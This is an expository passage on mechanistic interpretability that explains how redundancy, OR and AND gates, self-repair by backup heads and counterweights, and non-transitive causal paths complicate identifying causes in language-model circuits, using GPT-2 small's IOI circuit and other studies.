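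Neurons can also be redundant on one prompt without having the same function in general. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both promote the names of countries. On a prompt about a French election, either might be enough to produce the output. Mueller recommends more varied data, which would help distinguish the two neurons. But other prompts cannot show whether each neuron was enough on the prompt the analyst wants to explain.

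### Two objections

Mueller argues that the causes a circuit misses may not be a random sample, so the large number of combinations may not justify missing a few. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, circuits will consistently leave out the more redundant kinds. Mueller does not identify any such kind, so this bias is possible but has not been demonstrated.

Redundancy can still be a problem if causation is a matter of degree. Networks are continuous, so a component that doesn't change the answer may still change the margin. Mueller says this makes partial causes easier to handle, but points out that redundant components can still have very small individual effects. Researchers also usually apply a threshold to decide what goes into the circuit, which makes the result all or nothing again. In the example above, a threshold of 0.01 would keep both neurons,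 but in a real network a threshold that low might also keep many components that hardly matter.

Mueller concedes that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. By contrast, *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination a "ubiquitous feature of neural networks". The disagreement may be partly about what "overdetermination" means, since a network can have many dispensable components without any of them being enough alone. If a thousand neurons each contribute a thousandth of an effect, removing one makes almost no difference, but one alone can't produce the effect.

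*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguished function words, such as "of", from content words. Ablating this unit hardly changed the model's predictions. The researchers then removed the direction in the layer's output that carried the same distinction, which removed the distinction from every unit at once and did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Other units must therefore have carried the information too, but the experiment does not show whether any one of them would have been enough on its own.

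### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use the term noising for corrupting part of a clean run and denoising for restoring part of a corrupted run. They show that each can miss components that the other finds, depending on how the components combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend this analysis to three kinds of "gate", in which two or more components feed a receiver:

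- In an AND gate, the receiver works only if all its inputs are intact.
- In an OR gate, one intact input is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share.

They build each gate in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, except that one outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate, and ablation sets a head's output to 0. If x is the sum of the two outputs, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, the gates compute

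AND: ReLU(x − 1)

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ADDER: ReLU(x).

The table shows the results and how much the output changes when a researcher noises or denoises one head.

| Gate | Both heads intact | One intact | Neither intact | Change from noising one | Change from denoising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

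In the OR gate, noising one head has no effect because the other is intact, but denoising one head fully restores the output. In the AND gate, noising one head breaks the output, and denoising one head has no effect. In the ADDER gate, either test is enough to find the heads. Mueller likewise recommends testing in both directions, by ablating active components and activating inactive ones.

A faithful circuit can leave out redundant causes. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate, because a second OR edge would make the circuit larger without improving its score. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate.

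### Why gradient scores vanish on OR gates

In the toy OR gate, x is 2 on the clean run, and the output is flat for any x above 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both heads, so plain edge attribution patching (EAP) gives both a score of zero. A more accurate estimate of the effect of noising each head would not help, because noising either head alone leaves the output unchanged.

ACDC, which removes edges one by one, does better because it leaves each discarded edge corrupted while it tests the next. It drops the first OR edge it tests because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second, which has become necessary, so the edge it keeps depends on the search order. Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, also finds one of the two, depending on its random starting point.

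Query circuits use EAP-IG, which averages gradients along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the toy OR gate, if both head outputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5. In the AND gate the order is reversed, and each head again scores 0.5. EAP-IG can therefore detect OR edges that plain EAP misses, but its scores cannot distinguish them from AND edges. Chen and colleagues tested only plain EAP, so their results do not show how many redundant causes query circuits miss.

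### Gates in GPT-2 small

To find gates in a real model, Chen and colleagues ran each search method twice, once with noising and once with denoising, which at most doubles the computation. They labelled edges that only noising found as AND, edges that only denoising found as OR, and edges that both found as ADDER.

They then checked the labels on IOI sentences by ablating one or both of two edges into the same receiver. They measured the receiver's effect on the output as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For OR edges, the effect was 0.28 with both edges intact, 0.27 with either one ablated and 0 with both ablated. For AND edges, ablating one reduced the effect from 0.50 to 0.04 or less. For ADDER edges, ablating one roughly halved it, from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36.

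The OR result is the kind of evidence Mueller said was missing, but it comes from a small model, GPT-2 small, and the redundancy concerns one receiver's effect, not the choice of "Mary". *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports redundancy for whole tasks: language models contain several sets of attention heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the same task.

The proportion of each gate type depends heavily on the search method. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, OR edges made up about 25 percent of the total with EAP and 17 percent with Edge Pruning, while ADDER edges made up 43 and 60 percent. With ACDC, each type made up between 26 and 43 percent. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the noising and denoising circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will appear only there and be mislabeled as AND edges, so Chen and colleagues used circuits of about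 equal size. The percentages describe the circuits that each method returns, so they don't reliably estimate how much of the model is redundant.

ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, which fits Mueller's remark that effects are usually additive. OR edges into the same receiver almost always came from heads with the same function. For example, several heads that detect repetition fed the heads that stop the model from repeating a name. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions. The OR finding gives some support to Mueller's worry about bias, since a search that misses OR edges will tend to understate how many heads have the same function.

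Combining the noising and denoising searches made the circuits more complete, so removing them lowered the model's accuracy further. Removing a 5,000-edge IOI circuit that EAP found by noising left GPT-2 small with 29 percent accuracy, while removing a combined circuit of the same size left it with 9 percent. With ACDC, the accuracies were 26 and 21 percent, and with Edge Pruning they were 21 and 11 percent. Denoising alone achieved most of this gain, but its circuits were less faithful.

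Chen and colleagues also extracted circuits from a model that gave harmful responses to questions in a safety dataset. The model reproduced those responses with 92.7 percent accuracy. Removing the EAP circuit reduced this to 29.2 percent, removing the Edge Pruning circuit to 31.4 percent, and removing the combined circuit to 13.2 percent. On the standard tasks, EAP's noising circuits were clearly less faithful than the combined ones, but Edge Pruning's were about equally faithful, so a faithfulness test can miss this kind of incompleteness.

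These are all task circuits, and averaging over prompts can hide the gates that operate on individual prompts. Suppose two edges form an AND gate on half of the prompts and an OR gate on the other half. Noising one edge removes the whole effect on the first half and none of it on the second, so its average effect is 50 percent. Denoising one edge also averages 50 percent. These averages make the pair look exactly like an ADDER gate, although it is not one on any prompt.

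### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every combination of neurons within small groups on individual questions. It responded to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. The group mattered, but the demonstration did not show whether all 18 neurons were needed or whether others could have had the same effect.

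Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Answering "Scar" requires first identifying Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge. Yavuz tested three smaller models and kept the questions for which a model got both steps and the full question right, with the answer ahead of the bridge by a margin of at least 1.

For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons, six with the largest measured effects and six others with the largest gradient estimates. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Each test replaced a subset's activations at the last token with their values from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if "Simba" then outscored "Scar".

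| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest flipping set for each flipped answer | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Flipped answers with two disjoint flipping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sets that flipped the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma.

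In 8 of the 28 flipped cases, replacing a single neuron's value was enough to change the answer, so that neuron was a but-for cause relative to these replacement values. In the other 20, no candidate neuron could flip the answer alone, so a search for single neurons that change the answer would have missed them all, even though their effects on the margin were measurable. Adding up the single-neuron effects predicted the effects of the subsets fairly well, but the subset effects were on average about 20 percent smaller than the sum.

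In an OR gate, the joint effect is larger than the sum because each input has no effect alone, so there is little sign of OR gates within these groups. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why models express too much confidence in their answers, found a similar pattern. Ablating its ten top-ranked components together had a much larger effect than ablating any one, but a much smaller effect than the sum. However, Yavuz's selection made OR gates hard to find, because it favoured neurons with a large individual effect or a large gradient, and neurons that back each other up completely would have neither.

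Disjoint flipping sets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped answers with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, and so treats this finding as exploratory. The questions also differed in ways other than their margins. Some link would be expected, though, because it takes fewer neurons to overcome a smaller margin.

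Some of the effect came from disrupting the right answer in general. Values from a different two-step question also lowered the margin, by 85 to 92 percent of its original size, compared with 152 to 189 percent for values from the matching first step. Yavuz did not generate text to check whether the disjoint sets changed what the model wrote. Yavuz did run this check on four of the four-neuron sets for the *Lion King* question in Qwen. All four sets produced "Simba", but they had the same two neurons in common.

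The results also cover only the last token and 12 candidate neurons per question, so other neurons may form smaller flipping sets or additional disjoint ones.

### A causal-looking group with nothing specific to the question

In a separate study, Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the options by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron individually added up to almost exactly the combined effect, and they were similar on rephrased questions. Zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions.

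This result alone doesn't show that the neurons helped the model find the right capital. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question. They typically deviated from their average by 0.12, while their typical magnitude was 2.53. The model relied on this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about a particular capital.

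The group is therefore a partial cause of the margin if the alternative is setting its activations to zero, but hardly a cause at all if the alternative is using its activations from another capital question. For eight of the ten questions, disjoint subsets of the group each achieved at least half of the full group's effect. A random control cannot detect this problem because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than others. Yavuz recommends adding a control that uses activations from similar prompts.

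### Disjoint flipping sets and disjoint sufficient sets

Two disjoint flipping sets show that an analyst can change the answer from "Scar" by intervening in either of two separate places. Overdetermination requires two separate ways of producing "Scar", so the flipping sets don't establish that it had redundant causes. Yavuz calls some of these subsets "sufficient", meaning that they are enough to change the answer. Finding sets sufficient to produce "Scar" would require a faithfulness test on each subset.

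The three-component example shows how different the two can be. Raising the required score from 2.5 to 3.5 swaps them exactly.

| Score must be above | Margin | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.5 | {a} and {b, c} | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | {a, b} and {a, c} | {a} and {b, c} |

In the first row, the output is overdetermined. The sufficient sets are disjoint, but the flipping sets overlap. In the second row, the flipping sets are disjoint, but every sufficient set contains *a* and one other component. Either flipping set can change the output because the output needs at least one component from each.

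When contributions are positive and add up, an output cannot have both disjoint sufficient sets and disjoint flipping sets. Let T be the total score and t the threshold, and suppose that corrupted components contribute nothing. A sufficient set must contribute more than t, so two disjoint ones require T > 2t. A flipping set must contribute at least the margin, T − t, so two disjoint ones require T ≥ 2(T − t), or T ≤ 2t. Disjoint sufficient sets are therefore possible only when the margin is large, and disjoint flipping sets only when it is small. Yavuz's exploratory result fits this pattern, and the confident answers that lacked disjoint flipping sets are, if anything, more likely to be overdetermined.

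Other structures can have both disjoint sufficient sets and disjoint flipping sets. For example, if the output requires a or b, and also c or d, then {a, c} and {b, d} are disjoint sufficient sets, and {a, b} and {c, d} are disjoint flipping sets. Finding disjoint flipping sets therefore doesn't show whether the output was overdetermined.

Yavuz's experiment may be more informative about whether the answer "Simba" was overdetermined. The model gives this answer to the first-step question, and Yavuz copied activations from that run into the run on the full question. This is denoising if the aim is to explain "Simba". In the cases with disjoint flipping sets, copying either set was enough to make the bridge outscore the original answer. If copying more neurons' activations never undoes this, the bridge answer to the first-step question was overdetermined relative to the full question, because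 corrupting either set would have left the other to preserve it. Yavuz did not test this, and the full question probably already favours "Simba" to some extent, since the model has to identify him on the way to "Scar".

Disjoint sufficient sets do not prove overdetermination if components can cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with six components that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. On one input, three components are 1 and the other three are 0. Keeping any one of the three active components and setting everything else to 0 still gives the right output, so each is sufficient. But removing any one of them from the full network leaves two active, which changes the output to 0. Each is therefore also a but-for cause, and none is redundant. To establish redundancy, an analyst has to corrupt each sufficient set in the otherwise clean network and check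 that the output stays the same.

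## What if a backup component takes over when the first is removed?

In an OR gate, all the redundant components are active in the original run. A network can also contain components that contribute little in the original run but much more once researchers remove another component. Interpretability researchers call the resulting recovery self-repair. It resembles preemption, and it makes ablation miss causes for the same reason that preemption makes the but-for test miss them.

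### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking their account of how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences. In that account, three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while two "negative name movers" lower the score of the name they attend to. When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the average margin fell by only 5 percent.

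They then searched for heads that had a large direct effect on the output after the ablation, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Only four of these closely resembled the originals. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one paid more attention to the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subject of a clause.

A faithfulness test cannot reveal that a circuit lacks its backups. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's average margin, while the published circuit, which has both, missed it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average margin, C the circuit, M the whole model and K any set of components in the circuit. The incompleteness score

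|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. If K is the three name movers, the smaller circuit does badly without them, but the whole model does well because it still has the backups, so the score is large. The published circuit scored well when K was random or a whole class of heads. A targeted search still found sets with scores of up to 3.09, so the circuit probably leaves out other components that the model can fall back on.

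Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's answer than before.

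Late MLP layers changed too. In the original run, they often lowered the score of the model's most likely token, but they lowered it less when the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted this token. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish two measures of a layer's importance. An ordinary ablation, in which everything downstream responds, measures the total effect. Changing the layer while holding all other components at their original values measures the direct effect. In Halpern's terms, the total effect corresponds to the but-for test, and the direct effect to AC2 with every other component in the contingency W.

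Their toy model of self-repair shows the difference. The output is

y = x + f,

where x is 1 in the original run, and f is 0 if x is 1 and 1 otherwise. If we set x to 0, f becomes 1 and y stays at 1, so the total effect is zero. If we also hold f at its original value of 0, y falls to 0. So x is an actual cause of y = 1 but not a but-for cause. The paper ends by asking whether the responsible component is the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after ablation. It suggests Halpern's theory of actual causality as a way to find out.

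### Self-repair varies from token to token

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

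Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually partial. It also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes the correct token scored higher after the head was ablated than before. An average over many prompts therefore doesn't reliably show whether a backup took over on one of them.

Some self-repair comes from normalization rather than a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. It matters less for which name gets the higher logit, because rescaling multiplies the difference between the two logits by a positive number and so hardly ever changes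 its sign.

Another part comes from neurons that were cancelling the head's contribution. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the formula above, the self-repair is 0.7x, although no component has started to promote the token. Rushing and Nanda call this "anti-erasure".

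They also found that the backup name movers do move names on other kinds of text. So "backup" describes a head's role on a particular prompt, and the same head may be a primary component on another.

### Conditional co-ablation

Ablating components one at a time can miss both a primary component and its backup. The primary seems unimportant because the backup makes up for its loss, and the backup seems unimportant because it is doing little. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each candidate twice, before and after removing a chosen set of primary components. If S is this set and u is a candidate,

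score of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present.

The size of an effect combines the changes in all tokens' logits, with more weight on likely tokens. A backup gets a high score because its effect grows when S is removed. A component that has about the same effect with or without S gets a score near zero.

The second measurement is necessary because a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary path is present and 0 when it is not. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and the output is

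q + (1 − q) · b.

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b has no effect and its gradient is zero. Ablating n also has no effect, and its gradient is zero too, because n isn't in the formula. Any score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore rate b and n equally. When the primary path is removed, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

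In GPT-2 small, removing the three name mover heads lowered the average IOI margin by 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing just the eight documented backup heads lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of removing each group separately.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the other 141 heads by their scores and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best standard attribution score from the intact model reached 0.665. However, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. As a control, the researchers removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the AUC fell to about 0.40. The high score therefore depends on removing the right heads, which the analyst has to identify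 beforehand.

The proof applies only to perfectly dormant backups, and real ones are partly active. In the intact model, ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, almost as good as conditional co-ablation. The proof does not cover this measure because the measure compares each candidate with the primary heads instead of looking at the candidate alone.

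With the name movers as the set K, adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Removing the name movers then affected the circuit more as it affects the full model. Adding eight heads chosen only for the size of their effect after the removal lowered incompleteness even further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A lower incompleteness score is therefore weak evidence that the added heads are the right ones.

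### Freezing the backups

To apply the modified Halpern-Pearl definition with the backups as the contingency, a researcher runs the original prompt and stores the backups' outputs, then reruns it with the name movers removed and the backups frozen at the stored values:

[name movers ← removed, backups ← actual].

If the backups are held at their original values, they contribute what they did originally but cannot respond to the removal, just as Billy's rock is made to miss even when Suzy does not throw. Ablating the backups is a different test because it also removes any support they gave in the original run. It also gives them values they did not have in that run, which the modified definition does not allow for variables in W.

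Gong and colleagues ran the freezing experiment with several choices of backups. The margins below follow from their results and are averages over IOI prompts.

| Intervention | Average margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2.57 |
| Name movers removed | 2.29 |
| Name movers removed, documented backups frozen | 1.72 |
| Name movers removed, top eight heads from conditional co-ablation frozen | 1.39 |
| Name movers removed, eight heads most active alongside them frozen | 0.32 |
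| Name movers and documented backups all removed | 1.27 |

Whether the name movers pass the test depends on the effect we want to explain. Suppose the effect is "the margin is above 2", and treat the averages as if they came from one prompt. Removing the name movers leaves a margin of 2.29, so together they are not a but-for cause. Removing them while freezing the documented backups lowers the margin to 1.72, so the name movers satisfy AC2, and some minimal group of the three is an actual cause. Ordinary ablation misses this cause because it lets the backups respond to the removal.

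The effect "Mary outscores John" disappears only if the margin falls to zero or below, and no choice of eight frozen heads achieves this on average. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the name movers caused the model to score the right name higher. It doesn't rule that out either, because the definition lets us freeze any other components, including all of them.

Gong and colleagues did not report the effect of removing the name movers with everything else frozen, but their measurements allow an estimate. In the original run, the name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin of 2.57, so removing them would leave about 0.05, a small margin in favor of the same answer. On average, they therefore fall just short of being a cause of the model's preference. The margin and the contributions vary between prompts, so the name movers probably count as a cause on many prompts but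 not on others. They would count as a cause on more prompts if the analyst froze only the components that would otherwise raise the margin and let those that would lower it change.

Finding the right components to freeze is harder than running the test. Gong and colleagues froze each head alone to measure how much it contributed to repair. They did this for four kinds of primary heads, each in three sentence or sequence formats. Their score was positively correlated with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

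### Repair as released opposition

In the same experiment, removing the name movers' contribution of 2.52 raised the documented backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. So about half of the recovery came from heads that are not on the list of backups and that together had worked against the right name before the removal.

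Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general is existing opposition that ablation releases. An ordinary ablation tests only one alternative value of a signal, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when the signal disappears from one that always responds in proportion to it. They therefore varied the signal's strength.

Most of their experiments use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. The model has to answer "True" or "False". In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they found one or two MLP neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

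(a + a′)/2 + λ · (a − a′)/2,

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 gives the original activation, and a dose of −1 gives the activation from the partner statement. At 0, the neuron is halfway between and carries no information about which statement it is reading.

At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the margin fell. The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

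E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is the change in the contribution per unit of dose. When the core's signal is stronger, a component with positive γ (a relay) contributes more, and one with negative γ (a "counterweight") contributes less.

For one neuron in Gemma, on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. Its contribution is −1.06 in the original run, −0.33 when the core carries no signal and 0.40 when the core has the opposite signal. Removing the signal therefore raises its contribution by 0.73. The neuron still counts against the right verdict, only less strongly, which can be mistaken for compensation.

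The researchers tested 81 later directions in the four models. Each is a single neuron or a fixed combination of activations, chosen because its weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The slope was reliably negative for 52 directions and reliably positive for 16. Because the researchers selected the directions this way, these counts don't measure how common counterweights are in general.

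To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by 9 percent of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. This is a fairly easy test, since the new doses lie between the old ones and any smooth curve would do well. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off and the law failed.

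The results are still evidence against a backup that stays idle until the signal falls below some level and then switches on. Gong and colleagues' data are also evidence against this. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the backups' outputs grew at each step by between 3.6 and 3.9 percent of their original size.

The dose scale also matters for explaining a single prompt, because a standard ablation applies a different dose to each prompt. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one of GPT-2 small's name movers with its average output, the dose fell outside the range where the law holds, −1 to 1, for 40 percent of IOI prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for another name mover.

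### Do the IOI backups oppose the right name?

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the IOI circuit. They used two of the three name movers as the core and varied their signal between sentences with the names exchanged. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that the change could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, and no backup had a steeper slope than that.

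Two of the other three heads hardly responded. Gong and colleagues present one of these two as a clear example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed all three name movers. The results are compatible because the two experiments changed different heads in different ways. The third head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which became a straight line when the researchers also controlled the first negative name mover.

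A head can have a negative slope without having opposed the right name in the original run. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the head contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.5 at a dose of 0, so it follows the law exactly and is also a dormant backup. The documented backups seem closer to this case, since Gong and colleagues found that together they added 0.57 to the margin in the original run. "Counterweight" describes the negative name mover well, but for the backups it means only that they contribute more as the name movers' signal weakens.

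Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a slope from the weights alone, by comparing what the core writes to the residual stream with what the later component reads from it. The rank correlation on the true-or-false task was 0.73. They take this as evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. It surely does, but the same is true of a dormant backup, because its response to a missing signal also follows from fixed weights.

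Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of repair separately. They removed the ten most important name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, on IOI prompts, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Of that 0.97, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the right name and now suppressed it less, 0.51 from changes in all other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from rescaling. Reduced suppression by these heads was therefore about a third of the repair, though the 0.51 is a net figure and may include other components that also opposed the answer less.

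Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair was weaker in larger Pythia models. When they removed heads that had directly contributed 0.5 to the margin, the smallest model they tested (410 million parameters) recovered slightly more than the full loss, while the largest (12 billion) still lost 0.38. One reason is that suppression had reduced the smaller model's original margin by about 1.1 but the larger one's by only 0.2, so the larger model had less suppression to remove. At least on this task, ordinary ablation measures a head's direct contribution more accurately in the larger model.

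### Is a counterweight a case of preemption?

Urbaniak and colleagues describe preemption as a case where something prevents the second route from operating. A dormant backup fits this description, but a counterweight does not. Two toy networks show the difference. Both produce the output if the score is above 1.

In the backup network, a primary component p adds 3 to the score. A backup b adds nothing when p is present and 2.5 when p is absent. In the counterweight network, p also adds 3, and another component d always adds 2.5. A counterweight c subtracts 2.5 when p is present and nothing when p is absent.

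| Intervention | Score in the backup network | Score in the counterweight network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 + 2.5 − 2.5 = 3 |
| p removed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| p removed, b or c frozen | 0 | 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 |
| d removed | does not apply | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |

The first three rows have the same scores in both networks, so we cannot use the freezing test to tell a backup from a counterweight. In both networks, p is an actual cause of the output but not a but-for cause. The definition depends only on which values each intervention produces, so calling the other component a counterweight instead of a backup does not change whether p is a cause.

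The two networks differ in what else belongs in the explanation. In the backup network, p is the only cause, whereas in the counterweight network, d is a but-for cause, because removing it leaves a score of only 0.5. Since d contributed all along, no route was idle, and the case is more like overdetermination with a counterweight added. An analyst who assumes that a backup took over because the output survived the removal of p would leave out d, the one component the output depended on.

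Removing p lowers the score by 0.5 in both networks, but this result also means something different in each. In the backup network, p supplied the whole score of 3 in the original run, so the ablation understates its contribution. In the counterweight network, p added 3 but also triggered 2.5 of opposition, so the ablation accurately measures its net effect. Rushing and Nanda asked whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant if self-repair fully makes up for its loss, or important but compensated for. The component is important if the backup was dormant in the original run, but if there was a counterweight, other components had already cancelled its contribution in that run.

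Counterweights also make the frozen contingency harder to defend. If c is frozen, it keeps subtracting 2.5 in response to a signal that is no longer there. McGrath and colleagues' second toy model is a more extreme case. The output is again y = x + f, but now f = −x, so y is always 0. Suppose x is 1 and f is −1. If we set x to 0 and hold f at −1, y becomes −1. Under the modified definition, x = 1 is therefore a cause of y being 0, even though y would have been 0 for any value of x. A normality ranking could exclude this contingency as too far-fetched. But the contingency that reveals a real backup also holds a component at a value it would not have taken, so we would need some other reason to treat the two differently.

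An analyst can often tell a backup from a counterweight by measuring what the responding component contributed in the original run. A backup contributed little or supported the answer, while a counterweight worked against it. GPT-2 small has both kinds of component on IOI sentences. Self-repair varies so much between tokens that the analyst needs to make this measurement, and run the freezing test, on the prompt being explained.

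## Does a path through a circuit show that its start caused its end?

If the arrows in a circuit diagram stand for but-for dependence, A can make a difference to B, and B to C, without A making any difference to C. A path of arrows therefore doesn't guarantee that its start helped cause its end, though people usually read the diagrams that way. In the acronym example, features for "Digital" activate features that promote the letter D, and these activate features that promote "DAG". If each step is a but-for dependence, the two steps alone don't show that "Digital" helped cause "DAG".

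### The boulder and the dog bite

Mueller illustrates the problem with a standard example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, write the story as two equations:

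Duck = Boulder

Dies = Boulder and not Duck.

The boulder affects the hiker by two routes, one dangerous and one protective, and they cancel.

The end of a path can also fail to depend on its start when only one route connects them. Suppose a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so the bomber presses the detonator with the left hand and the bomb explodes. The bite changes which hand presses the detonator, and the explosion depends on the press. But the explosion doesn't depend on the bite, because without it the bomber would have used the right hand.

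In a network, each step of a path can be causal even though changing the start doesn't change the end. This can happen when effects cancel. In McGrath and colleagues' toy model, y = x + f and f = −x, so x changes f and f changes y, but y is 0 whatever x is. It can also happen when a change is too small to cross a threshold. Suppose that component A raises B from 2 to 3 and the model writes "Mary" whenever B is above 1. Corrupting A lowers B to 2, and setting B to 0 changes the answer, but corrupting A doesn't, because B is still above 1.

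Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, proves that if one variable ever depends on another, a path must connect them. But a path can also connect variables when neither depends on the other. For example, if Z determines only the sign of X, and Y is the absolute value of X, a path runs from Z through X to Y, but Y never depends on Z.

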